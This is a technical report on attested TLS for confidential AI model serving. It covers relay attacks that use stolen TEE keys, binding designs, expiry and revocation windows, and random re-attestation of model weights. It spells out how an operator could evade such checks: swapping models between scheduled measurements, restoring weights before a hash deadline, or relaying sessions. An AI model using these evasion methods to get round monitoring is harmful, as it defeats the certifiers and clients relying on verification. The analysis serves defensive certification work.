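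An attacker can therefore divert the connection to any server that runs the same software in a TEE. Sardar and colleagues warn that one compromised TEE could then break the security of every such connection. The risk depends on how widely the software is used. An image built for one company may run on eight machines, but strangers could run a public image with openly available weights on thousands. A client that also checks an ordinary certificate for the company's name would reject the strangers' machines, provided they don't have the certificate's private key.

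### The second study: seven bindings

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) studied relays in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, starting from a version in which they had already fixed diversion. They modelled the full key exchange described above, with the client authenticating the server but the server not authenticating the client. They assumed that the private key for the server's handshake signature might leak.

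They asked whether a piece of evidence could end up in a session other than the one for which the server produced it. In simplified notation, they required for all evidence $e$ and keys $k_c$ and $k_s$:

$$\text{Client}(e, k_c) \wedge \text{Server}(e, k_s) \Rightarrow k_c = k_s.$$

If a client accepts evidence $e$ in a session with key $k_c$, and the genuine server produced $e$ in a session with key $k_s$, the two keys must be the same. The study checks this at three levels, each with a different secret as the key. The weakest uses the shared value $g^{xy}$, the middle uses the key for the client's handshake messages, and the strongest uses the key that encrypts the client's data. A certifier needs the strongest level because its key protects the request.

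The study tried seven values in the part of the report that the machine can fill in:

- the random number that every TLS client sends
- a separate attestation nonce from the client
- an "early exporter", which both sides compute from the client's first message
- the server's public key
- the attestation nonce with the early exporter
- the attestation nonce with the public key
- the attestation nonce, the public key and the early exporter together

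All seven failed, and according to the developers of one affected product, none reached even the weakest level.

An attacker can forward either random number to a genuine machine. The early exporter adds little protection because it depends only on the client's first message, which the attacker can forward too. The public key is harder to get past because the attacker needs the leaked private key. Suppose an attacker extracts replica 5's signing key. The client connects to the attacker, who forwards the nonce to replica 5 and receives fresh evidence covering the nonce and the replica's public key. The attacker then picks a secret $y_A$ for the key exchange with the client and signs that handshake with the stolen key. Every check succeeds, but the encryption keys come from $y_A$, so the attacker can read the request and write the reply.

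The key that protects the client's data depends on handshake messages up to the server's final one, so it doesn't exist yet when the machine signs its evidence. Sardar and colleagues therefore conclude that attestation during the handshake can reach the middle level at most.

### The advisories and drafts

The researchers reported the problem to a vendor on 7 October 2025. It became public as CVE-2026-33697 in March 2026, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697* lists the affected versions as 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads in confidential virtual machines, on both AMD and Intel hardware. Cocos binds its evidence to a temporary key, so anyone who has that key can relay a session.

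*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, a September 2026 draft by the finders, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, collects the later history. It lists 14 published entries, which cover fewer than 14 separate flaws. Three record the original Cocos flaw in different databases, and five concern the same missing link in five software components from one vendor, Privasys. Judging by its title, a critical entry for Edgeless Systems' Contrast concerns undetected changes to software images, which are a measurement problem.

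Responses differed. An industry consortium archived its sample implementation on 22 July, and one vulnerable IETF draft was withdrawn the next day. On 4 September, Privasys stopped attesting during the handshake in two components, which now attest after it. Two days later, it disclosed a diversion flaw and a TOCTOU flaw in its client software. On 9 October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108268* (2026) reported a critical flaw in another Privasys product, affecting versions before tdx-v0.2.43 and tdx-gpu-v0.6.27.

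A successor to the withdrawn draft, still under discussion, has a new binding and adds a second attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues say the new binding can't stop a relay because it contains no secret shared by client and server. They grant that the second attestation may stop a relay, but see no use for the first one in that case. Their document is an individual draft that expires in March 2027 and doesn't represent an IETF decision.

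They also still list Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable. In March they criticised Meta for relying on the client's TLS random number alone. By September they had moved Meta's updated specification to the row that combines a nonce with the server's public key, which matches the procedure in Meta's white paper. A relay against WhatsApp would therefore need the private key for the connection under attack. A key stolen from an earlier request would not work, because WhatsApp creates a new key for each request.

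### Does the attack need a broken TEE?

Vendors have stressed this condition. In *TLS and TEEs*, written for Cocos, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina accept the formal result but add, "If the private key never leaves the TEE, our protocol is secure." They don't consider that sufficient, because the protocol's security then depends on a single assumption, and they plan a stronger binding. Sakurai, who works for a company in the same field, argues that leaking the key would require a physical attack under normal TEE assumptions.

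That last claim is too optimistic. In April, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed a software-only attack that let a malicious host read the memory of AMD's confidential virtual machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. The attack could also forge attestation reports, in which case no method of binding the evidence to the server would help. AMD has issued firmware updates.

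An attacker may also be able to guess a private key that never leaked. Sardar and colleagues point to AMD Zen 5 processors on which some instructions for generating random numbers could return values that weren't random enough and still report success. Virtual machines restored from the same snapshot may also repeat the state of their random-number generator, and so generate the same keys. The attestation report would contain the right public key, but it wouldn't show how the machine generated the private key or whether anyone else has it.

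One of two further Cocos advisories, both rated 9.1, describes a software error that could let Cocos's AMD verifier accept evidence with an empty binding field. Such evidence isn't tied to any connection, so an attacker could presumably relay it without a stolen key.

The leaked-key condition is still hard for an attacker outside the company to meet, especially where each connection has its own key, but the operator may be able to meet it easily. If the company creates the signing key on an office computer and installs it on all eight replicas, it already has a copy and can relay without breaking any hardware. Sardar and colleagues also note that the binding gives no protection if somebody outside the attested machine supplied the key. A certifier therefore has to check in the source code that each replica generates its own key inside the TEE, from a sound source of randomness, and has no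 function for exporting it.

### Releasing a secret only to attested machines

In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) replies to headlines about the research. He is head of engineering at Anjuna, which sells software built around the alternative he recommends. He is right that the studies leave AMD's and Intel's hardware roots, and remote attestation itself, intact, because the studies assume that the hardware is sound.

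In his alternative, a verifier attests each machine separately and gives it a secret if it passes. The machines use the secret to set up their encrypted connections, so a machine that never passed attestation can't complete one.

This works well between machines that all run in TEEs, such as the gateway and the replicas. A customer's laptop can't attest itself in the same way, so for public clients the secret would have to be the private key of the service's ordinary certificate. Those clients would then need no new software.

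Van Lare claims too much when he says that the pattern makes diversion impossible. Any approved machine with the shared secret can answer in place of another, and an attacker who extracts the secret from one replica can impersonate all eight until somebody replaces the secret. Like the criticised protocols, the scheme is secure only if its secret stays inside the TEE, and a secret shared for months is a better target than a key that lasts for one connection. Neither ProVerif study tested his design.

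Who runs the server that releases the secret is just as important. If the operator runs it, the operator can give the secret to an unapproved machine, and if the certifier runs it, the certifier has a copy of a key it could use to impersonate the service. It is better for each replica to generate its own key pair and for the certifier to sign only the public key, after evaluating the evidence. Nobody else then needs a copy of the replica's private key.

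### TLSLatch and the lifetime of a binding

Gu and colleagues compare designs by how long an attacker could use the stolen secret behind a binding. A *long-lived* binding lasts as long as a persistent key, such as an ordinary certificate's key. A *periodic* binding lasts until the operator's policy requires a new key. They classify RA-TLS, Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Alibaba's confidential model service as periodic. A *per-session* binding belongs to a single connection by construction.

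Their own system, TLSLatch, is in the last class. It signs a hash of the server's key share $Y$:

$$b = H(\text{server role},\ \text{group},\ Y),$$

where the group identifies the mathematical setting of the key exchange. Inside the confidential virtual machine, a small program watches outgoing network traffic. When it sees a server's reply from an active local connection, it records $Y$ and requests a hardware report containing $b$. On the client's computer, another program lets the first handshake message out and holds back everything after it. It computes $b$ from the $Y$ that the client received, compares it with the report, and releases the waiting data only if they match and the other checks succeed. Applications, TLS libraries and certificates stay as they are.

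An attacker who has stolen the signing key could try the relay described above. If it sends the client its own share $Y_A$, no approved machine will sign evidence for that share. If it forwards the genuine $Y$, it can't read the traffic because it doesn't know $y$.

TLSLatch signs only public data, whereas Sardar and colleagues insist that a binding needs a shared secret to stop relays. They disagree partly about where the guarantee comes from. Gu and colleagues rely on the measured program to endorse only shares its own machine created, and on the machine to keep $y$ private. Their argument seems sound under those assumptions, but they support it with a written proof rather than a ProVerif model. The proof also does not cover an attacker who copies $y$ or controls an approved machine that discloses requests.

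In tests, the system ran on Hygon, a Chinese processor whose confidential virtual machines resemble AMD's. A one-kilobyte request took 6.09 milliseconds on Linux, 13.04 on Windows and 10.53 on macOS, including connection setup. That was 2.89 to 5.84 milliseconds more than plain TLS. Transfers of 64 MB took 0.4% to 4.6% longer than with plain TLS. TLS+RA, which does include the shared secret but requires a modified TLS library, took 6.10 milliseconds for the small request on Linux.

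Throughput is the bigger constraint. The processor needs about 3.4 milliseconds for each report, and with 64 requests at a time the server handled 271 new connections per second. A batch mode reached 2,894 per second, or 94% of plain TLS, by covering many connections with one report every five seconds. In this mode, the client sends its request before it learns whether the right machine received it. The oldest connection in a batch waited 4.4 to 4.7 seconds on average for this confirmation, and later ones waited less.

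That delay defeats the purpose for someone who wants to keep a message secret. It is more tolerable for someone certifying weights, because a reply from the wrong model can be flagged a few seconds later, before anyone relies on it for something important.

### Eight replicas behind one address

Suppose first that the load balancer forwards encrypted traffic without reading it, so the client's TLS connection ends inside a replica. The client then needs evidence for that replica, on that connection. An attestation result for the service as a whole, or for whichever replica served a status page, isn't enough.

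The deployment can tie its hourly attestation results to the server that answers a request. Each replica generates a signing key inside its virtual machine, and the verifier includes the public key in the replica's attestation result. After every handshake, the replica signs a value derived from the new session with its signing key and sends the signature along with the result. The client checks the result and the signature before sending its request.

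| The client checks that | Otherwise it might accept |
|---|---|
| The ordinary certificate is valid for the company's name | A stranger's server with the same software |
| The verifier's result is current and covers the approved weights and policies | An old or unapproved replica |
| The result contains the public key of the replica on this connection | A result belonging to a different replica |
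| That key signed a value from this session | A signature relayed from another session |
| The replica is on the certifier's list of machines | An approved image in an unknown building |

A certifier could use Sakurai's method, TEE Anchor, for the list of machines. TEE Anchor records each processor's unique identifier in a certificate and compares it with the one in the evidence, which added about five milliseconds in tests on Intel hardware. The method excludes unlisted machines, but doesn't by itself stop a relay that uses a listed one. If the company gets its evidence from replica 5, the processor identifier will be correct even if a different server writes the reply.

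A thief who extracted a replica's signing key could relay sessions until the result expired, so this binding is periodic in Gu and colleagues' terms. TLSLatch would avoid that, but it needs a hardware report for each connection. At the speed measured on Hygon, eight replicas could accept about 2,170 new connections per second, which is probably ample for a model that takes seconds to answer. The hourly key is adequate for a certificate about weights if the certifier has confirmed that the image can't export the key. A service that handles secrets has more reason to use the stronger binding.

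Clients also have to repeat the checks whenever they reconnect, since the load balancer may choose a different replica. TLS normally lets a client *resume* an earlier session with a shortened handshake. If the replicas share resumption keys, a client that checked replica 5 could resume on replica 7 without new evidence. Gu and colleagues' proof requires resumption to be off, and the company should turn it off too unless it repeats the attestation whenever a session resumes. Later requests on an open connection reach the same machine but rely on the original evidence.

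In the arrangement from the measurement list, the client's connection ends at the company's gateway, because the gateway reads requests to apply its routing rules. The client can run the same checks on the gateway, but the gateway then has to run them on each replica it uses and refuse to forward anything if they fail. Attesting both ends of such an internal connection took 8.88 milliseconds with TLSLatch, compared with 6.10 for one end. As with WhatsApp's orchestrator, the certifier has to read the gateway's code, in this case to confirm that it runs these checks on the connection that carries the request.

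## Setting how long an attestation result may be relied on

A client can confirm that a current attestation result belongs to the server it is connected to and still get answers from a system that somebody changed a minute after the attestation. Expiry times limit the *exposure window*, the longest time for which clients can still accept a changed system as approved.

### Calculating the exposure window

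Suppose replica 5 signs its evidence at 14:00, and an engineer loads an unapproved filter one second later. The verifier's result is valid until 15:00. A client that checks the expiry only when it opens a connection can open one just before 15:00 and keep it for 30 minutes, so the unapproved filter may handle its requests for about 90 minutes, until almost 15:30. A client that checks the expiry before every request stops sending them at 15:00, which cuts the exposure to about 60 minutes.

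In general, let $d$ be the delay between signing the evidence and issuing the result, $L$ the lifetime of the result and $C$ the longest permitted connection. The window is

$$d + L + C$$

if clients check the expiry when they connect, and $d + L$ if they check it at every request. With a nonce, $d$ is a few seconds. With epoch IDs it can be several minutes.

Birkholz and colleagues warn relying parties not to keep using a result once they would consider it stale, even on a connection they opened while the result was still fresh. Following this advice takes very little work, because the client only has to compare its clock with an expiry time it already has.

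The calculation assumes that the next evidence would reveal the change. It would not reveal Wednesday's edit to the system prompt, because replica 5 would keep presenting Monday's digest, and the verifier would keep issuing results, until the replica restarted. Cutting the lifetime from an hour to five minutes would not help in that case. A certifier should therefore determine how the system prevents or records changes before working on short expiry times.

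### Who controls each limit

The *appraisal policy* can go stale, as the attestation result can. This policy is the set of rules the verifier uses to judge evidence, such as a rule setting the oldest firmware it accepts.

| Item | What makes it stale | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The replica changes after signing | The certifier, through the verifier's age limit |
| Attestation result | The replica or the certifier's requirements change | The verifier sets the expiry; a client can set a shorter limit |
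| Connection | The result expires while the connection is open | The operator sets the time limit; a client can disconnect earlier |
| Certificate issued on the strength of evidence | The replica changes after the authority issues it | The certificate authority |
| Replica's private key | Somebody copies it, or the replica changes and keeps it | The software image, whose code the certifier reviews |
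| Reference values | The certifier withdraws a version | The certifier; NVIDIA for the GPU's firmware |
| Appraisal policy | The certifier raises a requirement | The certifier; each client for its own rules |
| Firmware status | Somebody finds a flaw | The chip's manufacturer announces it; whoever runs the host installs the fix |
| Revocation lists | The manufacturer revokes a key after the verifier's last download | The manufacturer publishes them; the verifier decides how often to download them |

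The operator controls few of these, but it does control the connection limit. Raising that limit from 30 minutes to a day would extend the 90-minute window to 25 hours without changing the attestation results. The certifier should therefore include the connection limit among the measured settings, or have clients check the expiry at every request.

### Lifetimes that providers publish

A certifier that uses a commercial verifier may not be able to choose the result's lifetime. An attestation token is a result in a standard signed format. The following figures come from Microsoft's Azure Attestation FAQ, Google Cloud's guide to using attestation tokens outside its cloud, and Intel's *Attestation tokens and claims* (2026). The Google and Intel lifetimes are the time between issue and expiry in a published sample token, so other tokens may have different lifetimes.

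| Provider and item | Lifetime or expiry | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Azure Attestation token | 8 hours, which customers can't change | Undated |
| Google Cloud, sample attestation token | 1 hour | Sample from July 2024 |
| Intel, sample token for a processor and GPUs | 5 minutes | June 2026 |
| NVIDIA, certificate for a GPU in Intel's sample | 31 December 9999 | June 2026 |
| NVIDIA, certificates for the GPU driver and firmware reference values in Intel's sample | December and October 2027 | June 2026 |

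Google's default token fits the one-hour figure, since Google Cloud says that software in the virtual machine fetches a new one every hour.

A client can stop relying on a token before it expires. Microsoft's tokens always last eight hours, so a client can subtract eight hours from the expiry time to find the issue time, and reject any token issued more than an hour ago. The operator then has to request new tokens more often, and every client has to apply the stricter rule.

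Short lifetimes make the service more dependent on the verifier. If replicas renew their results halfway through each lifetime, the service can survive a 30-minute verifier outage with one-hour results, but only a two-and-a-half-minute outage with five-minute results. A five-minute lifetime is hard to justify for a locked image, whose weights can't change by ordinary means.

A client also learns little from a token's expiry about what the verifier found. Intel's sample is a correctly formed token, but its firmware status is "OutOfDate", and it lists six security advisories. A client that checked only the signature and the expiry would accept it. In a review for Google, NCC Group (2025) warned that a relying party that doesn't check Google's tokens for the label "STABLE" could admit a workload running on a debug image. The client therefore needs its own rules for these fields, or a verifier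 that issues a token only if every requirement is met.

A combined token can have one expiry that covers judgements by two companies. Intel checks the processor's evidence itself and sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's attestation service. That service signs its own tokens, according to NVIDIA's *Introduction*. The certifier has to approve both companies' rules, since either company could change its rules independently.

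### Certificates issued on the strength of evidence

Ordinary browsers can check a TLS certificate but not an attestation result. To avoid requiring new client software, a certifier could run a certificate authority that examines each replica's evidence and, if it passes, certifies the replica's public key for 24 hours.

The authority first has to make sure that the evidence is recent. A certificate request is a single message from the machine to the authority, which leaves no opportunity to send a nonce. Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols*, an IETF draft from May, add an exchange before the request:

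1. The replica asks the authority for a nonce.
2. The authority returns one of 8 to 64 bytes, and can state how many seconds it remains valid.
3. The replica generates a key pair, obtains evidence containing the nonce, and puts the evidence into its certificate request.
4. The authority has a verifier judge the evidence, then issues the certificate.

The draft fits this exchange into three existing protocols for managing certificates. The authority can create the nonce itself or get it from the verifier. If a machine has several components that produce evidence, such as a processor and GPUs, one of them can pass the nonce to the others. The draft expires on 18 November 2026, so its details may still change.

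The nonce's expiry limits only how long the replica has to submit its evidence, not how long the certificate lasts. The nonce also doesn't make the claims in the evidence any newer, as Tschofenig and colleagues point out.

Suppose replica 5 gets its certificate at 14:00 on Thursday and an engineer changes the filter a second later. Clients can open connections until 14:00 on Friday and keep them until 14:30, so the exposure window is 24 hours and 30 minutes. The evidence was genuine and seconds old when the authority examined it, but the authority never checked the replica again. More generally, Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues (2026) write in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* that evidence collected when a certificate is issued describes only that moment, and can't guarantee that the machine stays trustworthy for the certificate's lifetime or even for one connection.

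How long an attestation result can be relied on depends on the claim it supports. If the approved image generated the key inside the TEE and has no function for exporting it, the key's origin won't change. The certificate can therefore keep supporting the claim that this key belongs to a machine that once passed attestation, but it can't support a claim about the filter the machine is running later.

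Lifetimes can also add up. If the authority accepted a stored attestation result instead of fresh evidence, the result might already be almost an hour old when the 24-hour certificate began. With a 30-minute connection at the end, the window would be almost 25 hours and 30 minutes. Each further credential issued based on the previous one would add its whole lifetime to the window.

To prevent this, the authority can make each credential expire no later than the one it is based on. According to *All access tokens aren't created equal* (2023), when a workload exchanges an outside token for a Google access token, the new token expires when the outside token does, or after one hour if that is sooner. Google Cloud also gives the attestation token the same expiry as the challenge the machine answered, so a machine that waits before answering gets a shorter-lived token. If replica 5's certificate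 expired with its hourly attestation result, the window would return to 90 minutes. The authority would have to issue at least 192 certificates a day for the eight replicas, which an automated system could easily manage.

### Withdrawing approval from an unchanged machine

A replica can also stay the same while the policy used to appraise it changes. Birkholz and colleagues note that this policy, like the machine, might change immediately after the verifier issues a result.

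Suppose the certifier discovers on Thursday that version 1 of the output filter lets dangerous replies through, and withdraws its approval at 14:00. Replica 5 is still running version 1, as it reports. Nothing on the replica has changed, so no register gets a new entry, and measuring it more often wouldn't reveal the withdrawal. Clients have to learn of it from the certifier.

The verifier keeps a copy of the certifier's reference values and refreshes it every 15 minutes, a figure invented for this example. It last did so just before 14:00, so it can still approve version 1 until almost 14:15. The result it issues then lasts until 15:15. A client can open a connection at the last moment and use it until 15:45. With $R$ for the refresh interval, the window is

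$$R + d + L + C,$$

or 105 minutes. The table compares this with the window for a change on the replica, leaving out the few seconds for $d$.

| What clients rely on | The replica changes | The certifier withdraws approval |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour result, checked at every request | 60 minutes | 75 minutes |
| One-hour result, checked when a connection opens | 90 minutes | 105 minutes |
| Eight-hour token, checked when a connection opens | 8 hours 30 minutes | 8 hours 45 minutes |
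| 24-hour certificate, checked when a connection opens | 24 hours 30 minutes | 24 hours 45 minutes |

If the certifier runs the verifier, it can delete the old reference value immediately and save the 15 minutes. It can also tell the company's gateway to stop using the affected replicas and close their connections, which could take seconds. But the gateway belongs to the operator, which loses business when the service stops, so the certifier shouldn't promise the public a faster recall than the expiry times alone would enforce.

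Clients can act sooner if the certifier publishes a signed list of withdrawn versions. Each attestation result then has to name the versions it covers, because a client couldn't compare the list with the single yes or no that Birkholz and colleagues allow as a result. The list also needs an expiry time, since an operator who controls the client's network could otherwise keep supplying an old copy.

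The loader's signed updates make it fairly easy to replace a recalled policy. But the recalled version still has a valid signature from the certifier, so an engineer could reinstall it. The loader should refuse any bundle with a lower version number than the current one. It may lose that number after a restart, so the verifier also has to reject the recalled version permanently.

Recalling weights is more disruptive. Restarting eight replicas one after another takes 80 minutes, during which some of them still serve the recalled model. Restarting all eight together takes the service down for ten minutes, and it has to stay down if the certifier has approved no other model. The company and the certifier should agree in advance which earlier model can take over, because they will be under pressure to delay a recall that leaves customers without a service.

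### Revoking hardware keys

A recall can also concern the hardware. Physical attacks have exposed attestation keys, and an attacker who has such a key can answer every nonce with a newly signed forgery, however short the lifetime of attestation results. The only remedy is revocation, which the manufacturer has to publish and every verifier has to check for.

A verifier can easily omit that check. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025) examined parts of the code for dstack, Phala Network's software for running containers in Intel TDX virtual machines. It found that the library that verified evidence did not check revocation lists, although Intel's documentation includes the check in its minimum procedure. Phala had rewritten Intel's library in another programming language, and the new version lacked the check, which the original performs.

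zkSecurity downloaded Intel's list and found that it already contained revoked certificates, with "key compromise" as the stated reason for the two it shows. A verifier built on this library would have accepted evidence that relied on them. The consultants rated the finding as low severity, and Phala has since added the checks. For a certifier the flaw is worse than that rating suggests, because without the check a revocation never takes effect, however short the results' lifetimes are. The certifier can test for it by presenting evidence whose certificate is on a test revocation list.

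A verifier that does check for revoked keys may be using an old list. Intel's list was dated 12 June 2025 and gave 12 July as the date of the next update. If a verifier kept its copy until then, a key that Intel revoked on 13 June could pass for another 29 days. The last attestation result and connection would then extend this by up to 90 minutes. Downloading the list every day would reduce the 29 days to one.

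Cloud providers sometimes do the caching. Microsoft stores Intel's certificates, revocation lists and firmware status, and Azure Attestation uses the stored data when it checks evidence. Caching keeps attestation working when Intel's servers are unreachable. Microsoft says it also greatly reduces failures caused by invalid or revoked certificates. This helps if a machine has received a valid replacement certificate, but a certifier wants attestation to fail when a key is compromised. Microsoft says only that it fetches new versions periodically, so the certifier should ask for the longest interval between fetches.

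The GPU's certificate in Intel's sample expires at the end of the year 9999, so in practice only revocation can end it. The sample records an online check in which the revocation service returned the status "good" and the right nonce. The nonce prevents anyone from substituting an answer from before a revocation. However, the check requires the revocation service to be available whenever the verifier evaluates evidence. If the service is down, the verifier must either reject healthy replicas or accept a risk that it can't measure.

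Even a perfect revocation check can't protect against a stolen key until the theft is discovered. No expiry setting limits how long that takes, since a thief who works quietly may never give the manufacturer a reason to revoke the key.

### Updating while two versions are valid

In a planned update, the certifier needs both the old and new versions to be valid during the changeover. Suppose it approves version 2 of the weights at 09:00 on Monday, and the company restarts one replica every ten minutes until 10:20. If the certifier withdrew version 1 at 09:00, replicas still waiting to restart would lose their attestation results and the service would lose capacity.

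During this time, both versions count as approved. A customer may start a conversation on version 1, reconnect, and continue it on version 2. The company can also choose which version each customer gets, perhaps keeping the cheaper one for some. If the attestation results include the version, customers and auditors can at least see which one was used. The certifier should allow the overlap only if version 1 is still acceptable, and therefore not if it was recalled as dangerous.

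The overlap also needs an end time. Suppose the certifier sets it at 11:00, which leaves the company 40 minutes to deal with problems. If the verifier keeps issuing one-hour results for version 1 until 10:59, clients could accept that version until 11:59 and use it on open connections until 12:29. Since the verifier knows the end time in advance, it can instead make every result for version 1 expire by 11:00. After that, clients could use version 1 only on connections that are already open, until 11:30 at the latest. If they check the expiry at every request, they would stop using it by 11:00.

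Google's tokens use labels for a similar purpose. In the sample from Google Cloud, the base image has the labels "LATEST", "STABLE" and "USABLE". A client that requires "LATEST" would presumably reject the previous image as soon as Google released a new one, while requiring only "STABLE" should leave time to update.

An overlap is manageable if the certifier knows about the update, but zkSecurity found two ways an update could go unnoticed. In dstack, the evidence covered a configuration file that named the containers to load. If the file asked for the "latest" version of a container, whoever controlled the online store could replace the contents, and the next start would load different software without changing the measurement. Phala agreed to tell customers that production systems must identify containers by hash. Google's sample token includes both a name ending in "latest" and the container's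 hash, and a certifier should use the hash as its reference value.

The other problem was that, in dstack's default test set-up, the key service gave an updated application the same long-term keys without checking the hash of its new configuration, even though the evidence recorded that configuration. A malicious host could add a start-up script that ran with full privileges and leaked the keys. Phala responded by extending its documentation. In the example deployment, each replica should generate a new key when it restarts with version 2, and the verifier should stop accepting the old key when version 1 expires. Otherwise someone with a copy of the old key could still use it after the model it authenticated is gone.

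## Checking again while the model is serving

An expiry time makes replica 5 renew its attestation result every hour, but a new signature over Monday's hash of the weights provides no new evidence about the model. To detect a change in the weights, either measured code has to read the weights in use again or someone has to test the model's outputs.

*Re-attestation* means producing and judging new evidence while the service is running. Mihalcea and colleagues include it in the security goals they propose to the IETF group designing attestation for secure connections. They want a client to be able to request new evidence during a connection, periodically or on demand. Ideally, the client could also tell whether a change to the machine followed a policy the client accepts, but they know of no current system that guarantees this. They write that frequent attestation may shorten the exposure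 window, but that the TOCTOU gap "cannot be entirely eliminated".

The document is a draft that expires on 7 December 2026, and it contains no proof of that statement. The statement is clearly right for a server that measures itself at intervals, because a change can always come just after a measurement. It is too sweeping for a small device with hardware like RATA, which records every write to program memory. No such hardware exists for the weights on a GPU server, so a certifier has to decide when to check and what to check each time.

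### When to check

The simplest way to trigger a new check is on a fixed schedule. If the verifier measures replica 5 every hour on the hour, an engineer can load an unapproved model at 14:01 and restore the approved one at 14:58. The replica passes every check, although customers get the unapproved model for 95% of that hour. Scheduled checks still catch accidents, such as an update that left last month's filter settings in place, because nobody is trying to hide those.

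Random check times are harder to plan around, but they can still leave predictable gaps. If the verifier picks one random minute in each hour and checks at 14:05, the engineer knows that the next check won't come before 15:00. The verifier can avoid this by drawing each waiting time from an exponential distribution, so that the time since the last check gives no clue about the next one. With an average wait of one hour, about 5% of the gaps will last more than three hours, so the verifier should also set a maximum.

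Mihalcea and colleagues propose also checking AI agents just before a high-impact action, such as starting a payment, changing a configuration or running a privileged command. In their example, the agent already has an open connection to another party. Before acting, it must send fresh evidence, tied to that connection, about whatever affects its behaviour at that moment, including its enabled capabilities, policy settings and permissions. They want this to work without a new TLS handshake. In a related use, a governance body, rather than the other party, checks the evidence.

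Suppose replica 5 is allowed to call a payment tool. Before each payment, its loader could hash the policy bundle again in a few milliseconds, and the bank could compare the digest with the approved one. This would confirm which policy is in force when the payment goes out, but the model may have chosen the recipient ten minutes earlier, under an altered prompt that the engineer has since replaced. So the bank also needs the register's record of changes since the conversation began.

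Finally, the replica can send evidence with every response, so that none goes unchecked. But it has to answer within seconds, so it can't hash 140 GB each time.

| Trigger | What an engineer might still do | What replica 5 could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | Change the model between checks and restore it in time | All the weights and the policy bundle |
| Random times | Make a short change and hope that no check comes | All the weights or a random sample, and the policy bundle |
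| Before a high-impact action | Restore the approved state just before the action | A random sample of the weights, and the policy bundle |
| With every response | Change something that the evidence doesn't cover | The policy bundle, the request and the reply |

### The chance of catching a short swap

If random checks come at an average rate $\lambda$ and an unapproved model runs for a total time $T$, the probability that at least one check falls in that time is

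$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda T}.$$

With one check an hour on average, a ten-minute swap has a probability of $1 - e^{-10/60}$, or about 15%, of coinciding with a check. For twenty such swaps, the probability that at least one coincides with a check is about 96%. This probability depends only on the total swapped time, so it is the same for a single swap lasting three hours and twenty minutes.

These odds are good against an operator who swaps in a cheaper model to save money, because the savings only add up over many hours, but poor against an engineer who switches off a filter once for one customer. To catch a single ten-minute swap with 95% probability, the verifier would need about 18 checks an hour.

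The calculation assumes that a check during a swap always detects the swap. That is true only if the operator can't restore the approved state before the replica replies, which is hard to ensure for a large model.

### Restoring the model before the reply

Suppose replica 5 can load weights from its disk at 7 GB per second and hash them at 2 GB per second. Loading 140 GB then takes 20 seconds and hashing it takes 70. The verifier has to give an honest replica at least 70 seconds to reply, and an engineer who sees the nonce arrive can use that time to reload the approved weights.

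The engineer can start hashing before the model finishes loading. Loading is faster than hashing, so the hash function can read each part of the model just after it is restored. The reply arrives almost as soon as an honest one would, so no deadline can separate the two. Faster hashing would help. If many processor cores together hashed 20 GB per second, an honest replica would reply in seven seconds, and an engineer who needed 20 seconds to restore the model would miss a ten-second deadline.

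An engineer who controls the measuring code can skip restoring the approved model and have the code hash the approved file on disk while the GPU keeps running a different model. The measuring code therefore has to read the GPU's memory, and the engineer must be unable to alter that code. The certifier also needs reference values for the weights as they appear in GPU memory, since serving software often rearranges them or splits them across several GPUs.

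Measuring the weights again is most useful when, for example, an intruder has taken over the serving software but not the kernel, or a hardware fault has damaged the weights. It is less useful with a locked image, which can protect the measuring code but also blocks the ordinary ways of swapping the weights. It is also less useful against an intruder who controls the kernel, because they can change the weights and falsify the new measurement too.

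### Checking a random sample of blocks

The replica can reply faster if it hashes only part of the model. With the Merkle tree from the start-up check, measured code can verify any of the 35,000 blocks of 4 MB without reading the rest. If a fraction $p$ of the blocks differ from the approved ones, the probability that $n$ randomly chosen blocks include at least one of them is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

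If 0.5% of the blocks differ, a sample of 919 blocks has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The sample totals about 3.7 GB, which replica 5 can hash in less than two seconds. The verifier could set a deadline of five seconds, which is too short for the engineer to restore the whole model.

This works only if the engineer doesn't know which blocks the replica will check, because restoring just those 919 would take about half a second. The measuring code should therefore choose the blocks inside the TEE, using its own random numbers, and read them immediately.

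Half a percent of the blocks is 700 MB of weights. Replacing the model or retraining all its layers would change nearly every block, so even one sample would probably reveal it. A small edit is much harder to find. If only one block differs, 919 samples have about a 2.6% chance of including it. Sampling also doesn't close the gaps between checks. If random checks average one an hour, a ten-minute swap still has an 85% chance of falling between them. The policy bundle is small enough to hash in full at every check.

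### AttestLLM: a check after every hundred tokens

A machine can also schedule repeat checks by token count instead of elapsed time. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is designed to do this on phones and similar devices with a built-in language model. It assumes the attacker is a reseller who replaces the manufacturer's model. The model runs outside the TEE because the standard TEE on such devices has only 10 to 32 MB of protected memory. *AttestLLM* enlarges the protected area to 512 MB, which is enough to examine a few layers at a time.

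Before selling the device, the manufacturer adjusts the weights slightly to give each layer a *watermark*, a hidden signature of about 20 bits on average. To read it, the TEE feeds secret test data into the layer and decodes the output with a secret key. After every 100 tokens the model generates, the TEE picks a few layers at random, copies them into protected memory and compares their signatures with the expected ones. If any bit is wrong, the TEE resets the device.

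For an 8-billion-parameter model with 36 layers, the TEE checks four layers each time. If an attacker has altered four layers, the probability that a check misses all of them is

$$\frac{\binom{32}{4}}{\binom{36}{4}} \approx 0.61.$$

A 100-token reply triggers one check, which the altered model would evade 61% of the time. A 1,000-token conversation triggers ten checks, which reduces the probability of evasion to $0.61^{10}$, or about 0.7%.

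The checks increased the time per token by 8% to 9% on average across models with 1 to 15 billion parameters, while running the entire model inside the protected area increased it by 473% to 626%. The watermarks had little effect on the models' accuracy.

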